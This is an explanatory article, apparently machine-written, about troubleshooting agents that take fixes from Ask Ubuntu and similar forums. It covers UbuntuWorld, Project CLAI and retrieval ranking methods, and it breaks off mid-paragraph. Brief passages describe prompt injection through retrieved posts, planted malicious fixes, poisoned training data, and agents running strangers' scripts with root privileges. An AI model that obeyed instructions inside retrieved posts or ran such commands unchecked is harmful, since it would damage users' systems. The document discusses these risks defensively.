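# Ask Ubuntu and other question-and-answer sites as a source of fixes for troubleshooting agents

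## What an agent does with a question-and-answer site

A troubleshooting agent is a program that reads a computer's error messages, chooses commands and runs them, with or without a person approving each one. Most now consist of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and requests permissions. When the model has no ready fix for an error, the agent can look for one on a question-and-answer site, where users post problems and other users post answers and vote on them. Ask Ubuntu serves users of Ubuntu, a free operating system of the Linux family. Stack Overflow is a related, much larger site for programmers. A retrieved fix is a command or change that an agent takes from a post.

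People did this by hand first and still do. *Project CLAI* (Agarwal, Barroso and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual steps: copy the error, search for it in a web browser, copy the top answer, and come back to try it. An agent follows the same steps faster and, in some setups, runs the command without a person reading the answer first.

### One error from start to finish

A lot of repair work on Ubuntu involves typing shell commands into a terminal, a window for text. A shell command is a line containing a program's name followed by any details the program needs. The shell, usually Bash on Ubuntu, starts the program and shows its output, including errors. For example, `apt-get install gedit` starts the program apt-get, which downloads and installs a text editor named gedit.

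Gedit comes as a package, an archive that holds the program's files, a list of the other packages it depends on, and often small scripts that run during installation. To find it, apt-get reads the machine's copy of the package index, a list of package names, versions and download locations. Running `apt-get update` refreshes this copy. An outdated copy is a common cause of failed installs because it can point to a version the server no longer has.

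Suppose an ordinary user types the install command and gets "Permission denied". Installing a package changes system-wide directories, which on Linux normally only the administrator account, root, can modify. A command with root privileges can do almost anything, including replacing any program, reading any user's files, creating new accounts or erasing the disk. Typing `sudo` in front of a command runs it with root privileges if the machine's configuration allows that user to do so.

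*UbuntuWorld 1.0 LTS* (Chakraborti, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2016) uses this error to illustrate an early agent that learned from Ask Ubuntu. The agent searches the site's posts for the text of the error and finds answers such as "prefix the command with sudo". The process has seven steps.

1. Read the error. The agent needs the message and the command that produced it. It should also collect the Ubuntu release and the versions of the packages involved, because the message often leaves them out.
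2. Search. The query can be the raw error text or the model's rewording of it. Raw text tends to contain file paths and user names that appear in nobody else's post.
3. Choose a post. "Permission denied" matches a huge number of questions, and most of them have nothing to do with apt-get.
4. Take out a command. Forum answers are prose for human readers. "Prefix the command with sudo" contains no complete command at all, so the agent has to put together `sudo apt-get install gedit` itself. Other answers offer several alternatives, or commands with a blank for the reader to fill in.
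5. Check it. A pre-execution check is any test that a command must pass before the harness lets it run: a list of forbidden commands, say, or a second model's opinion, or a person pressing "y".
6. Run it.
7. Test the result. The minimum is to see whether the error has gone. It is better to see whether the user now has what they wanted, which in this case means that gedit opens.

An agent may have to repeat the steps from the start, because each repair can uncover another error. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that opening a text file can take a single command, or it can require installing the editor first, which requires an internet connection and sudo.

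A current language model would add the sudo without looking anything up, so the example illustrates the steps but doesn't show why an agent should search. Search is more useful when a fault is rare or newer than the model's training data.

### How Ask Ubuntu works

Ask Ubuntu opened to the public in October 2010. It belongs to the Stack Exchange network and runs on the same software as Stack Overflow, another site in the network. According to Ask Ubuntu's *Help Center*, anybody can ask or answer a question, and votes move the best answers to the top. Ubuntu's community guide to the site says that anyone can answer by pasting in a command, but a great answer includes the knowledge readers need to teach themselves. An agent that extracts only the command loses that knowledge and often the conditions under which the command makes sense, such as "only if you have an Nvidia card".

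Up-votes and down-votes add up to a score for each question and answer. Separately, the asker can mark one answer as accepted. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, this means the asker found that the answer "worked for them personally". Some askers never accept an answer, and those who do may leave the mark where it is after a better answer arrives. On most sites in the network, though not on Stack Overflow, the software pins the accepted answer to the top of the page, as Meta Stack Exchange explains. A program that takes the first answer may therefore get the asker's choice instead of the answer with the most votes.

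Accepted answers have also become rarer on at least one sister site. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of the network's site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Among questions that got an answer, the share with an accepted one fell by 19.4 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by another 5 points by 2025. It is unclear whether Ask Ubuntu followed the same path, but if it did, an agent that uses only accepted answers could miss a growing share of the recent material.

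Readers use comments, the short notes under a question or an answer, to report that a fix failed on their release or broke something else. An agent that fetches only the text of an answer misses these warnings. In June 2017, Stack Exchange counted 899,000 comments on Ask Ubuntu, compared with 265,000 questions and 344,000 answers.

When a question repeats an older one, users can close it as a duplicate and link it to the original. This helps a search program because several wordings of the same problem then lead to one set of answers. But duplicates are a burden for the site's users. Chakraborti and colleagues listed them among the main causes of Ask Ubuntu's troubles in 2016, along with questions that gave too little information about the machine and left out the error logs. Old questions that lack these details are also hard for an agent to use, because they give it nothing to compare with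 the machine it is troubleshooting.

Tags sort questions by subject, and some tags stand for a release. Ubuntu numbers its releases by year and month, so 24.04 came out in April 2024. In a copy of the site from September 2025, Ask Ubuntu's *Questions tagged [24.04]* lists 3,399 questions and reserves the tag for problems specific to that version. In one question, a warning about a missing "Signed-By" entry appeared after an upgrade from 23.10. A question without a release tag may therefore apply to every release, or its author may have forgotten to add one. The use of a tag can also change when its release expires. Support for 24.10 ended on 10 July 2025, and Ask Ubuntu's *Questions tagged [24.10]* now restricts the tag to questions about upgrading to a supported release.

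Ask Ubuntu had 381,000 questions, 482,000 answers and 1.2 million users on 19 October 2021, according to Stack Exchange's list of its sites. It presumably has somewhat more questions today, but probably not many more, since even Stack Overflow received only 3,862 new questions in December 2025, down from more than 200,000 a month in early 2014, as Techzine reported.

On the same list, Ask Ubuntu's share of answered questions was 64 percent, which is low for the network. The site for the typesetting system TeX had 90 percent and the one for English usage 93. Chakraborti and colleagues reported 65 percent for Ask Ubuntu in August 2016, so the share barely changed over five years in which the site gained some 140,000 questions. A sister site's *Unanswered Questions* page counts questions with "no upvoted or accepted answers", and one near the top of its list has three answers, none of them upvoted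 or accepted. If Ask Ubuntu's percentage uses the same definition, roughly 137,000 of its questions in 2021 had no answer that anyone had endorsed. An agent can find a question that exactly matches its error but has no answers, or only answers that nobody has endorsed.

An agent could in principle post a new question, but it would have to wait for an answer. On the Ethereum site, the median time to a first answer had reached 12.83 hours by 2025. Agents mostly read existing posts, and they can use sites other than Ask Ubuntu. *Terminal Lucidity* (2025), a study of the problems people have with terminals, describes Server Fault as a site for system administrators, Super User as one for power users, Stack Overflow as one for programmers, and Unix & Linux as one that draws on all of these groups. A post from Unix & Linux may well concern a different Linux distribution, one that does not have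 apt-get.

### How posts reach the agent

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also gives it documents to work from. A search program takes the error, or a query based on it, and returns a handful of posts. The harness copies their text into the model's input next to the error before the model writes its answer. The model can therefore use a fix posted yesterday without any new training. However, the posts and the user's instructions reach the model as one run of text, which allows prompt injection, where the model follows an instruction in a post that its user never gave.

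The posts can come from a live web search, in which the agent sends a query to a search engine and opens some of the results. It gets each page with its latest edits. The results also include whatever else the search engine ranks highly, such as blogs, vendors' manuals, other forums, and sites that republish old Stack Exchange answers.

Stack Exchange also offers an API, which returns posts as records with separate fields for score, tags, dates and acceptance. A harness can request questions tagged 24.04 and sort them by votes without parsing a web page. People who build on the API have their own question-and-answer site, Stack Apps, which had 2,700 questions in 2021.

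Finally, the agent can search a stored copy. Stack Exchange has long released its posts in bulk under Creative Commons licences, which permit copying with attribution. Stack Overflow's *introducing stack exchange data explorer* (2010) announced a public tool for querying these releases, which were then monthly. The copy of Stack Overflow used in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) runs to 6 January 2026 and contains 60,371,716 questions and answers. Ask Ubuntu is far smaller and fits on a laptop. One of the command-line helpers that Agarwal and colleagues built works this way, keeping an index of posts from the Unix site and searching it whenever a command produces an error. An agent can still search a local copy when a network fault has left the machine offline.

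An offline copy goes out of date. One copy of Ask Ubuntu ends at 30 September 2025, so an agent using it misses later corrections and deletions until someone downloads a newer copy. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) reports that 4,663 of the 3.55 million answers in a September 2023 copy, about one in 760, were missing from the April 2024 copy. Even this small share matters, because moderators delete answers they have reason to distrust, and a planted fix (a malicious command or package posted as a solution) would be a prime candidate. An agent with the old copy could still find it. Live search has the opposite weakness, because it can return an answer posted ten minutes ago that nobody has had time to vote down.

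### Correct, applicable and safe

Asking whether a retrieved fix works combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the answer is correct, meaning that the command resolves the fault described in the post. The second is whether it applies to the machine at hand, with its own release, packages, configuration and actual fault. The third is whether the command is safe to run, considering everything else it changes and whether anyone can undo it.

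For the install command that was missing sudo, the answer to each question is yes, as long as gedit is the package the user wanted. If the case changes slightly, the questions can have different answers. The program ssh, which logs in to other computers, also reports "Permission denied" when the other computer rejects the user's key. The advice to use sudo is still a correct answer to the question it was posted under, but it doesn't fix this fault. Differences between releases can also matter. According to a question tagged 24.04, the official Ubuntu images for Docker, a tool that runs software in isolated containers, now include a user with the ID number 1000, which the 22.04 images did not. Instructions that create a new user with that number worked on 22.04 but conflict with the existing user on 24.04.

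A fix can remove the error and satisfy the user but still be unsafe. Running `chmod -R 777` on a directory resolves many "Permission denied" errors by letting every account on the machine change every file inside. An agent can also try a safe fix that leaves the original error in place, such as clearing the cache of downloaded packages, which is harmless on nearly any machine.

The site's signals are better evidence of whether a fix is correct or applicable than of whether it is safe. Acceptance is evidence that a fix worked for one person on one machine on the day they tried it. A high score adds other people's experience, though voters may not have run the command. Release tags, when the asker has used them, help show whether the fix applies to a given system. Apart from occasional comments, nothing on the site specifically indicates whether a fix is safe. If a command installed the requested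 program and a hidden second one, it would solve the asker's problem, and the asker could accept it in good faith. The agent's own test would also miss the hidden program, because it checks whether the error is gone.

Without root privileges, a bad command can mostly damage only what the user's account can reach, though that may include every document the user cares about. A command run with sudo has root privileges and can damage the whole system. Many fixes on Ask Ubuntu begin with sudo because repairing an operating system generally requires it.

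## The first systems: UbuntuWorld and Project CLAI

UbuntuWorld, the 2016 system behind the gedit example, could turn on root privileges and install software, but it ran only commands from a short list its developers had written. It used Ask Ubuntu only to decide which one to try next.

Chakraborti and colleagues built UbuntuWorld because they thought Ask Ubuntu could not keep up with its users. In August 2016 the site had more than 370,000 registered users and 238,000 questions. It ranked third among 158 Stack Exchange communities by traffic or number of users, but five places from the bottom by share of questions answered. By their account, the number of questions that had waited more than 72 hours for an answer was growing exponentially. They blamed duplicates, vague questions, a shortage of experts relative to newcomers, simple questions that experienced users didn't care to answer, and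 new releases that kept bringing new dependency problems. They argued that a program could handle most of the load, since most questions were covered in the documentation or repeated old ones. They didn't test that claim on the site's questions, and the experiments they presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2017 dealt with much simpler tasks.

### What the agent could see and do

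The agent represented the machine as a list of true-or-false variables. One published example has eight: whether the internet connection is on, whether sudo is on, whether each of three programs (gedit, the browser Firefox and the media player VLC) is installed, and whether each of them has a file open. Each combination of values is a state, so eight variables give 256 states. The state also included the goal, which let the agent learn different behaviour for "open a file in gedit" and "open a file in VLC".

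The actions covered opening and closing programs, installing and removing them, and handling internet access and root privileges. Each action used Python code that ran the matching Bash command and read its output.

Chakraborti and colleagues also wrote the rules of this small world in a formal planning language. For example, installing a program with apt-get requires sudo and the internet to be on. Opening VLC requires VLC to be installed and sudo to be off, so an agent that turned sudo on to install VLC must then turn it off. A planning program used these rules to compute the shortest solution to any task, which never took more than five actions. The learning agent did not have the rules, so it had to find out what each action did by trying it.

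### Learning from rewards

The agent used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number as a reward for each, and comes to prefer the actions that lead to high rewards. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The value estimates the total reward to expect from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. After each action the agent updates one entry:

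Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest value in the table for any action in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Both are between 0 and 1.

The agent received −10 for every action, which favored short solutions. It got 5 back if the action changed the state, because that showed the command was at least applicable, and another 100 if the action reached the goal. An intermediate step that changed the state therefore earned −5 in total, and the step that finished the task earned +95.

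Suppose the machine is online, sudo is off, gedit is missing, and the user wants a file open in gedit. Suppose also that gedit opens with sudo still on. The shortest solution is to turn on sudo, install gedit and open the file. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for easy arithmetic, and start with a table full of zeros. When the agent first opens the file, it earns 95 and the task ends, so there is no later reward to count:

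Q = 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · (95 + 0.9 · 0) = 47.5

The two earlier actions each earned −5 and led to states where no action had a positive value yet, so both now have a value of −2.5. After one complete success, turning on sudo therefore has a lower value in the table than actions the agent has never tried, which are still at 0. Repeating the same three actions corrects this.

| Run | Turn on sudo | Install gedit | Open the file |
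|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | −3.8 | 17.6 | 71.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 38.4 | 83.1 |

The reward for reaching the goal travels back one action per run, so turning on sudo has a positive value only after the third run. This assumes the agent has already found the right sequence. An agent that picks actions at random will run apt-get without sudo, get "Permission denied" and lose 10 points many times before it has a success to learn from. The forum was meant to shorten this trial and error.

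### How a post became a choice of action

At each step the agent took the action with the highest value in its table, picked an action at random, or consulted Ask Ubuntu. It consulted Ask Ubuntu as follows:

1. It took whatever text the last command had printed, for example "Permission denied".
2. It used that text to query a stored index of Ask Ubuntu, built with the open-source search software Lucene. For each word, the index lists the posts that contain it.
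3. It collected the accepted answers from the top five posts.
4. It compared those answers with the manual pages of the commands it had available. A manual page is the reference text that comes with a Linux command.
5. It ran the action whose manual page was the closest match.

The comparison used TF-IDF, which gives a word a high weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in the rest of the collection. The answer "prefix the command with sudo" shares the rare word "sudo" with that command's manual page, so sudo ranks first.

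The method does not account for what an answer tells the reader to do. An answer that says "Never use sudo for this" would score about the same as one that recommends sudo, since both contain the same rare word. File names and options count only as more words, and the order of commands has no effect. Later retrieval methods also compare meanings.

A parameter β controlled how often the agent used the forum instead of acting at random. It followed a damped sine, a wave whose swings get smaller over time. Early in training the agent alternated between forum suggestions and random actions, and later it relied more and more on its own table. Good suggestions could lead it to the goal sooner than random actions would. But the same error text always retrieved the same five posts, so an agent that explored only through the forum could repeat one bad suggestion indefinitely. Random actions let it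 try something else. Chakraborti and colleagues expected some bad suggestions, because of noise in the posts and errors in their own search and matching. When the agent followed one, it lost a few points and recorded the loss in its table.

An earlier system followed support text much more closely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009) trained a program to carry out Microsoft's help articles in Windows 2000. Their dataset had 128 articles. The program went through each article sentence by sentence and turned the words into left-clicks, right-clicks, double-clicks and typing. Its performance came within 11 percent of that of a version trained on hand-labelled examples.

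Branavan and colleagues found it too hard to check automatically whether the computer problem was fixed, so they instead rewarded the program when words in the article's next sentence matched something on the screen. A program could earn that reward by following an article perfectly without fixing the problem. UbuntuWorld could test whether the agent had succeeded, but only because each goal was a set of values for variables that the agent could already read.

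### What the forum data improved

Chakraborti and colleagues first trained a plain learner that did not use the forum. Because real installations are slow, they trained it on an emulator that imitated the known rules without running any commands. The learner worked through 1,000 problems five times, for a total of 5,000 attempts, each limited to 30 actions. After about 3,000 attempts, the average length of its solutions settled near that of the best possible ones.

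They then gave this learner 200 randomly generated tasks, all of which involved opening files from various starting states. Its solutions were about as long as the planner's and much shorter than a random agent's.

The agent with forum data trained on the real terminal and reached the same level within 1,000 episodes, with no repeats. The figure of 3,000 comes from the emulator, so the two numbers don't establish a threefold gain. Chakraborti and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also running a plain learner on the real terminal. The forum agent learned faster than that learner too, which supports their conclusion that the posts helped.

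The forum helped the agent learn faster but did not improve its final performance. The 200 test tasks don't measure the forum's effect, because the agent that solved them had trained without it. The planner already had the rules and needed no training. Learning from posts would be worthwhile where nobody has written the rules down, which is normal on a real machine, but in this experiment the rules were already written.

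In a demonstration, a user asked the trained agent how to open Firefox, then uninstalled Firefox and asked again. The second time, the agent turned on root privileges, installed the browser and opened it. These steps were sensible, but the task was much simpler than the faults people bring to Ask Ubuntu, such as a driver that stops working after an upgrade.

### Why it could not simply grow

Chakraborti and colleagues gave the agent only actions whose effects it could reverse. For example, the agent could reinstall gedit after removing it. They call such an environment ergodic. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally explains the term as meaning that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Strictly, it means that the learner can get from any state to any other. Many learning methods assume this and explore by favouring states they have rarely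 visited. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that a robot helicopter trained this way would crash before it had learned much and could not recover on its own.

Many actions on a Linux machine can't be undone. Deleting the only copy of a file is one, unless someone has set up a way to roll the machine back to a saved earlier state. A list of approved commands doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same action can be harmless in one plan and disastrous in another, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with a small constructed example. For example, removing a package does little harm if the machine can download it again, but it may not be able to if that package runs its network connection.

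They propose restricting the learner to plans that leave it able to return to its starting point with some chosen probability. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They therefore use an approximation that rules out some safe plans along with the unsafe ones. UbuntuWorld avoided the problem by leaving out everything irreversible.

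The variables also limited the agent, because the developers had to supply them by hand and the agent could not detect a fault that no variable described. Each new true-or-false variable doubles the number of states that a table-based method has to cover, so twenty variables give more than a million states. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a larger system would need methods that estimate values for states the agent has never visited.

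The experiment also didn't measure whether the forum answers were correct. Chakraborti and colleagues didn't report how often the top five posts contained a working fix, or how often the selected action was the right one. The faster learning implies that the suggestions were better on average than random guesses from a short list, which is a low bar. An answer that was wrong for its original question could still help if it mentioned the right command.

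### Project CLAI puts the answer in the terminal

Three of the researchers behind UbuntuWorld later worked on Project CLAI (Command Line AI), released as open-source software in 2020. It did not use UbuntuWorld's trial and error. Agarwal and colleagues built it into Bash, where it passes each command and its output to a set of small programs called skills. A skill can leave the command alone, change it before it runs, or add to the output. One skill, fixit, suggests corrections from an existing tool, such as `python` when a user types `puthon`.

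The helpme skill searches stored Unix & Linux posts after an error and returns the most relevant post with its accepted answer. Agarwal and colleagues also say the index holds each post's highest-rated answer, so it is not quite clear which answer a user would get when the two differ.

Project CLAI's own example of helpme shows how irrelevant the returned post can be. A user can list the contents of a directory named clai, but `cd clai`, the command to enter it, fails with "Permission denied". On Unix-like systems, listing a directory requires read permission and entering it requires execute permission, so the likely fix is `chmod u+x clai`, which gives the owner execute permission. Helpme returned a post about the difference between `type cd` and `which cd`, two ways of finding out what sort of command cd is. It also offered to run `man sudo`, which opens the manual page for sudo. Sudo would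 not have helped much, because cd is built into the shell and sudo starts separate programs.

One screenshot can't establish an error rate, but the developers chose to publish this example. The suggestion was at least harmless. In the examples for howdoi, a related skill that takes questions in plain English, the suggested commands also just open manual pages (`man su` and `man df`). The user gets a post to read and a pointer to the documentation, but still has to work out the fix.

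Several skills may respond to the same event, so each response comes with a confidence score. By default, CLAI shows the response with the highest score if it is above a threshold. Other settings adjust the threshold based on user feedback, or learn which skills the user prefers. The weakness is that each skill sets its own score. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the scores over time, based on whether users accept a suggestion or type something similar as their next command. But users accept or reject a suggestion before they know the result, so their choices mostly measure how convincing the suggestion looked.

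When a skill proposes a command, the user types "y" to run it, "n" to refuse it or "e" for an explanation. For helpme, the explanation includes an extract from the post and a link to the full page, where a careful user can read the comments and notice if the question was about a different problem. Approval is required by default, but according to *Command Line Artificial Intelligence CLAI*, the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub, the command `clai auto` lets skills run commands without approval until the user enters it again.

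Agarwal and colleagues also surveyed employees of a large technology company and got 235 responses, more than three-quarters of them from software developers and people who run software systems. A large majority were comfortable acting on CLAI's suggestions. Very few felt negative about getting help with errors inside the terminal, while many were neutral about handing over whole tasks. About 80 percent wanted a response in under three seconds. CLAI's developers found that a command took about two seconds with skills installed, which left little time for a more thorough search.

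The survey shows that people wanted this kind of help and expected to use it, but it didn't test whether the suggestions fixed anything. Willingness to act on advice also carries a risk when the advice can be as far off as the post about `which cd`.

### From hint to command

The UbuntuWorld agent used posts as hints for choosing from a list of reversible actions, so a bad answer could at most make it waste an action. If an answer told readers to download a script from a stranger's website and run it with sudo, the agent would only have used the answer's word counts to choose an action, perhaps apt-get. Helpme showed the full text of the answer in the terminal, but a person had to decide what to do with it. Neither system could reliably turn an answer's prose into a complete new command.

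A contest that grew out of CLAI shows how hard that step still was in 2020. Teams built systems that translated English descriptions of tasks into Bash. The organisers scored the results from −1 to 1, based on the programs and options in each command (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition*). They ignored details such as file names, so a command could get full marks and still need those details filled in. The winner scored 0.532. A simple TF-IDF search, which returned the commands attached to the most similar known descriptions, scored 0.472. The organisers judged even the top systems too weak for real applications.

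Their report also recommends heavier penalties for wrong commands that change the machine's state than for those that don't. It warns that someone could inject harmful commands by manipulating a system's training data. At least one team had added material from Stack Overflow questions to its training data.

Language models soon made the specialised translators unnecessary. CLAI's list of skills came to include gpt3, named after an early large language model from OpenAI. By early 2025, the best systems used general-purpose models, according to *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025). In the tools the paper describes, users still accept, reject or edit each command because the model may get it wrong.

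Agents then began to run the commands themselves. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts early agent software, which limited the model to a fixed set of structured actions, with newer tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which let it run any command in the shell. The paper's tasks, collected from recordings of real terminal sessions, involve 1,280 different commands and are far more varied than opening files in three programs. In May 2026 the best of the eight models tested solved 62.5 percent of a manually checked set of 200 tasks.

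An agent of this kind can turn a post's description of a fix into a complete command, replace a package name that has changed since the answer appeared, combine steps from two answers, or recognize "never use sudo for this" as a warning. It can also copy a line that downloads a stranger's script and run it with root privileges. A post can now supply the agent with commands, including ones its developers have never seen.

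*Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), lists respecting permissions and controlling side effects among the skills a terminal agent needs, alongside writing commands and reading their output. UbuntuWorld's developers dealt with side effects in advance by leaving out every action the agent couldn't reverse. With an open shell, a person or program has to judge whether each new command can be reversed, often when the only description of what it does is the post it came from.

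## Matching an error to the right post

An agent that builds its own commands from posts needs ones about the same fault on a comparable system. To find them, it needs a query, facts about the machine and a way to rank the results.

### From error message to query

Error messages mix text that is identical on every machine with details of one machine. Suppose apt-get stops with the error `Could not get lock /var/lib/dpkg/lock-frontend`, followed by a note that the lock belongs to process 4182 (unattended-upgr).

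The agent should leave the process number out of the search because it changes every time. It should keep the name in brackets, which identifies the program holding the lock, Ubuntu's automatic updater. It should also keep the path, since every Ubuntu machine has that file and people paste its name into their questions. It should drop a path like `/home/maria/thesis`, which other people's posts are unlikely to contain. A reasonable query is `apt-get "Could not get lock" /var/lib/dpkg/lock-frontend unattended-upgr`. The agent can use the Ubuntu release to sort the results rather than as a search term, since many posts that apply to 24.04 don't include it.

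A web search also sends the query to another company. Error output can contain user names, host names, internal addresses and sometimes a password that a program printed with the failed command. It is safest for the harness to remove these with fixed rules before the model sees the text, because a model that has read a password may copy it into a query. Searching a stored copy of the forum keeps the query on the machine, but the error output still leaves the machine if the model runs on someone else's server.

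Many agents have the language model write the search query. *Agent KB* (2025), a system that lets agents reuse earlier solutions, prompts the model for search terms specific enough to find relevant material but broad enough to catch related cases. It also prompts for a mix of technical terms and everyday expressions. This mix suits a forum, where some people paste the error and others describe the problem in their own words, such as a computer that "won't save anything".

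The name of the program is usually a good search word, but software can fail to recognize it. Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, trained models to label the packages, commands and hardware in Ubuntu bug reports. One labelled the `cd` command as a peripheral, probably confusing it with a CD-ROM drive. An agent can avoid some of these mistakes because it has a record of the command it ran.

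### Facts about the machine

Before searching, an agent on Ubuntu should read at least the release (`lsb_release -a`), the kernel version (`uname -r`), the installed version of the package (`apt-cache policy <package>`) and the log entries around the failure (`journalctl`). These checks don't change the system, and neither does reading `/var/log/apt/history.log`, which lists recent package changes and helps when something has recently stopped working.

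A tool called linux-mcp-server gives a model this kind of information. Engineers at Red Hat, a company that develops Linux systems, started it. "MCP" stands for model context protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools. Fedora Magazine's *Talk to your Fedora system with the linux-mcp-server!* describes tools for reading system information, services, processes, logs, network settings and storage, on the local machine or on others over ssh. In the version it describes, every tool is read-only. If the model requests the last 100 log entries for a service, the server builds the `journalctl` command, so the model doesn't write shell commands itself. The model can read only the log files on an approved list.

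In an example from late 2025, a laptop running Fedora, another Linux distribution, kept losing its Wi-Fi connection. A small open-weight model, gpt-oss:20b, used the server to read the hardware details and logs, and found this line repeating every few minutes:

`ath12k_pci 0000:c2:00.0: failed to enqueue rx buf: -28`

The line would make a good query without `0000:c2:00.0`, which is the card's address inside this laptop. The line was useful because the article's author had not known whether to blame the laptop or the router.

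The model's explanation and repairs were much worse. It misidentified error −28 as an out-of-memory error, which is number 12 on Linux. Error 28 means "No space left on device", which in a network driver presumably refers to a full queue. The model also recommended `sudo apt update`, although Fedora's package manager is dnf. A reader searched the kernel's source code for two of the recommended driver settings and found neither.

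The model suggested another distribution's package manager even after requesting the system information, so collecting the facts is not enough. The harness can add the distribution and release to the search. In replies to readers, the author suggested telling the model to favor Fedora answers or giving it a search tool for Fedora's documentation. The author ran the model locally because data about a personal system is sensitive, but acknowledged that larger hosted models give better results.

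### Matching words

UbuntuWorld ranked texts with TF-IDF. BM25, a refinement of the same idea, is still a standard way to rank documents by the words they share with a query. The score of a post d for a query q is a sum over the query's words t:

score(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the post, |d| is the post's length in words and L is the average length of all posts. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repetition counts, and b, often 0.75, sets the penalty for length. With N posts in the collection, n of which contain the word, its weight for rarity is

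IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Suppose a program fails with "No space left on device" although the disk has plenty of room. The actual cause is a shortage of inodes, the records a file system keeps about its files. Ubuntu's usual file system, ext4, creates a fixed number of them, and a huge number of tiny files can use them all up. The forum has two candidate posts:

- Post A: "No space left on device: /boot is full, so remove old kernels."
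- Post B: "Cannot save any files. df shows free space, but inodes ran out."

Post B has the right cause. (The command `df` reports free disk space.) Both posts have twelve words. If that is also the average length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its IDF to the score. With invented but plausible counts for a collection of 100,000 posts, the scores for the query "No space left on device" are:

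| Word | Posts containing it | IDF | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 40,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| space | 5,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| left | 4,000 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 0 |
| on | 80,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| device | 10,000 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Total | | | 9.66 | 3.00 |

Post A scores much higher, and an agent that follows it will remove kernels even though the machine has enough disk space for them. But suppose the agent first runs `df -i`, which reports inode usage, finds that all inodes are in use, and adds "inodes" to the query. If only 100 posts contain that word, its IDF is 6.90, enough to outweigh the whole error message, so Post B now scores 9.90 against Post A's 9.66.

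A post's length also affects its rank. In a post twice as long as the average, a term that appears once adds only 0.71 times its IDF to the score. A question with a long pasted log can therefore rank below a short one, even if the log contains the exact error.

### Matching meanings

Embedding search can find posts that share no words with the query. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The harness computes a vector for every post in advance, then one for the query, and compares them by cosine similarity:

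cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. Post B would do better here than under BM25, since "cannot save any files" is close in meaning to "no space left". But the query still contains nothing about inodes, and embeddings tend to blur exact details such as error numbers and releases, which can decide whether a fix applies.

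Search systems often combine the two methods, then apply a reranker, a model that reads the query and one candidate post together and scores how well they match. This is too slow to do for a whole forum, so the reranker scores only the top hundred or so results.

*FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on 672 Stack Overflow questions from January 2023 to June 2024, covering five programming topics that were new or had new versions. Each method searched code and documentation from GitHub, cut into between 25,000 and 117,000 pieces per topic. OpenAI's GPT-4o split each question's accepted answer into three or four key facts and judged which pieces supported them. The table shows the percentage of those facts that the top 20 results covered. "Combined" means BM25 plus three embedding models.

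| Topic | BM25 | Combined | Combined, then reranked | Combined, with the answer's facts as the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 47.5 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 88.1 |
| Yolo v7 and v8 | 34.2 | 62.7 | 73.3 | 87.6 |
| Laravel 10 and 11 | 60.2 | 74.8 | 67.1 | 88.8 |
| Angular 16 to 18 | 55.1 | 71.9 | 64.1 | 88.1 |
| Godot 4 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 81.4 |

Combining methods helped on every topic. Reranking the combined results improved them on three topics and made them worse on two. Thakur and colleagues suspect this is because the reranker handles some programming languages better than others. An agent's developers would have to test a reranker on Linux posts before relying on it.

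An agent can't match the results in the last column because it doesn't have the answer yet, but they show that much of the missing material could be found. Much of the difficulty is vocabulary. On LangChain, BM25 alone rose from 47.5 to 73.9 percent when the query contained the answer's facts, the same effect as adding "inodes".

These figures probably overstate how well the search works, because Thakur and colleagues dropped any question containing a fact that no document supported. GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect. An expert who checked 60 of its positive judgments fully agreed with 71.7 percent of them. Forum posts might be easier to find than documentation because their authors describe symptoms and paste errors, but FreshStack doesn't test that.

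### Searching with a guessed answer

If searching with an answer's wording finds better material, the agent can use hypothetical document embedding (HyDE). A language model first writes a plausible answer from memory, and the search then looks for real posts whose vectors are close to that answer's vector. The invented answer may get details wrong, but it uses the vocabulary of an answer.

In *Never Come Up Empty*, Lei, Noei and colleagues (2025) compared seven designs for searching 3.4 million Stack Overflow posts about Java and Python, all with accepted answers. Some designs searched with the question and others with GPT-4o's guess at the answer. Some returned whole answers and others single sentences. They ran each design at nine similarity thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the answering model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, received only posts that reached the threshold. GPT-4o then scored each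 final answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, correctness and detail.

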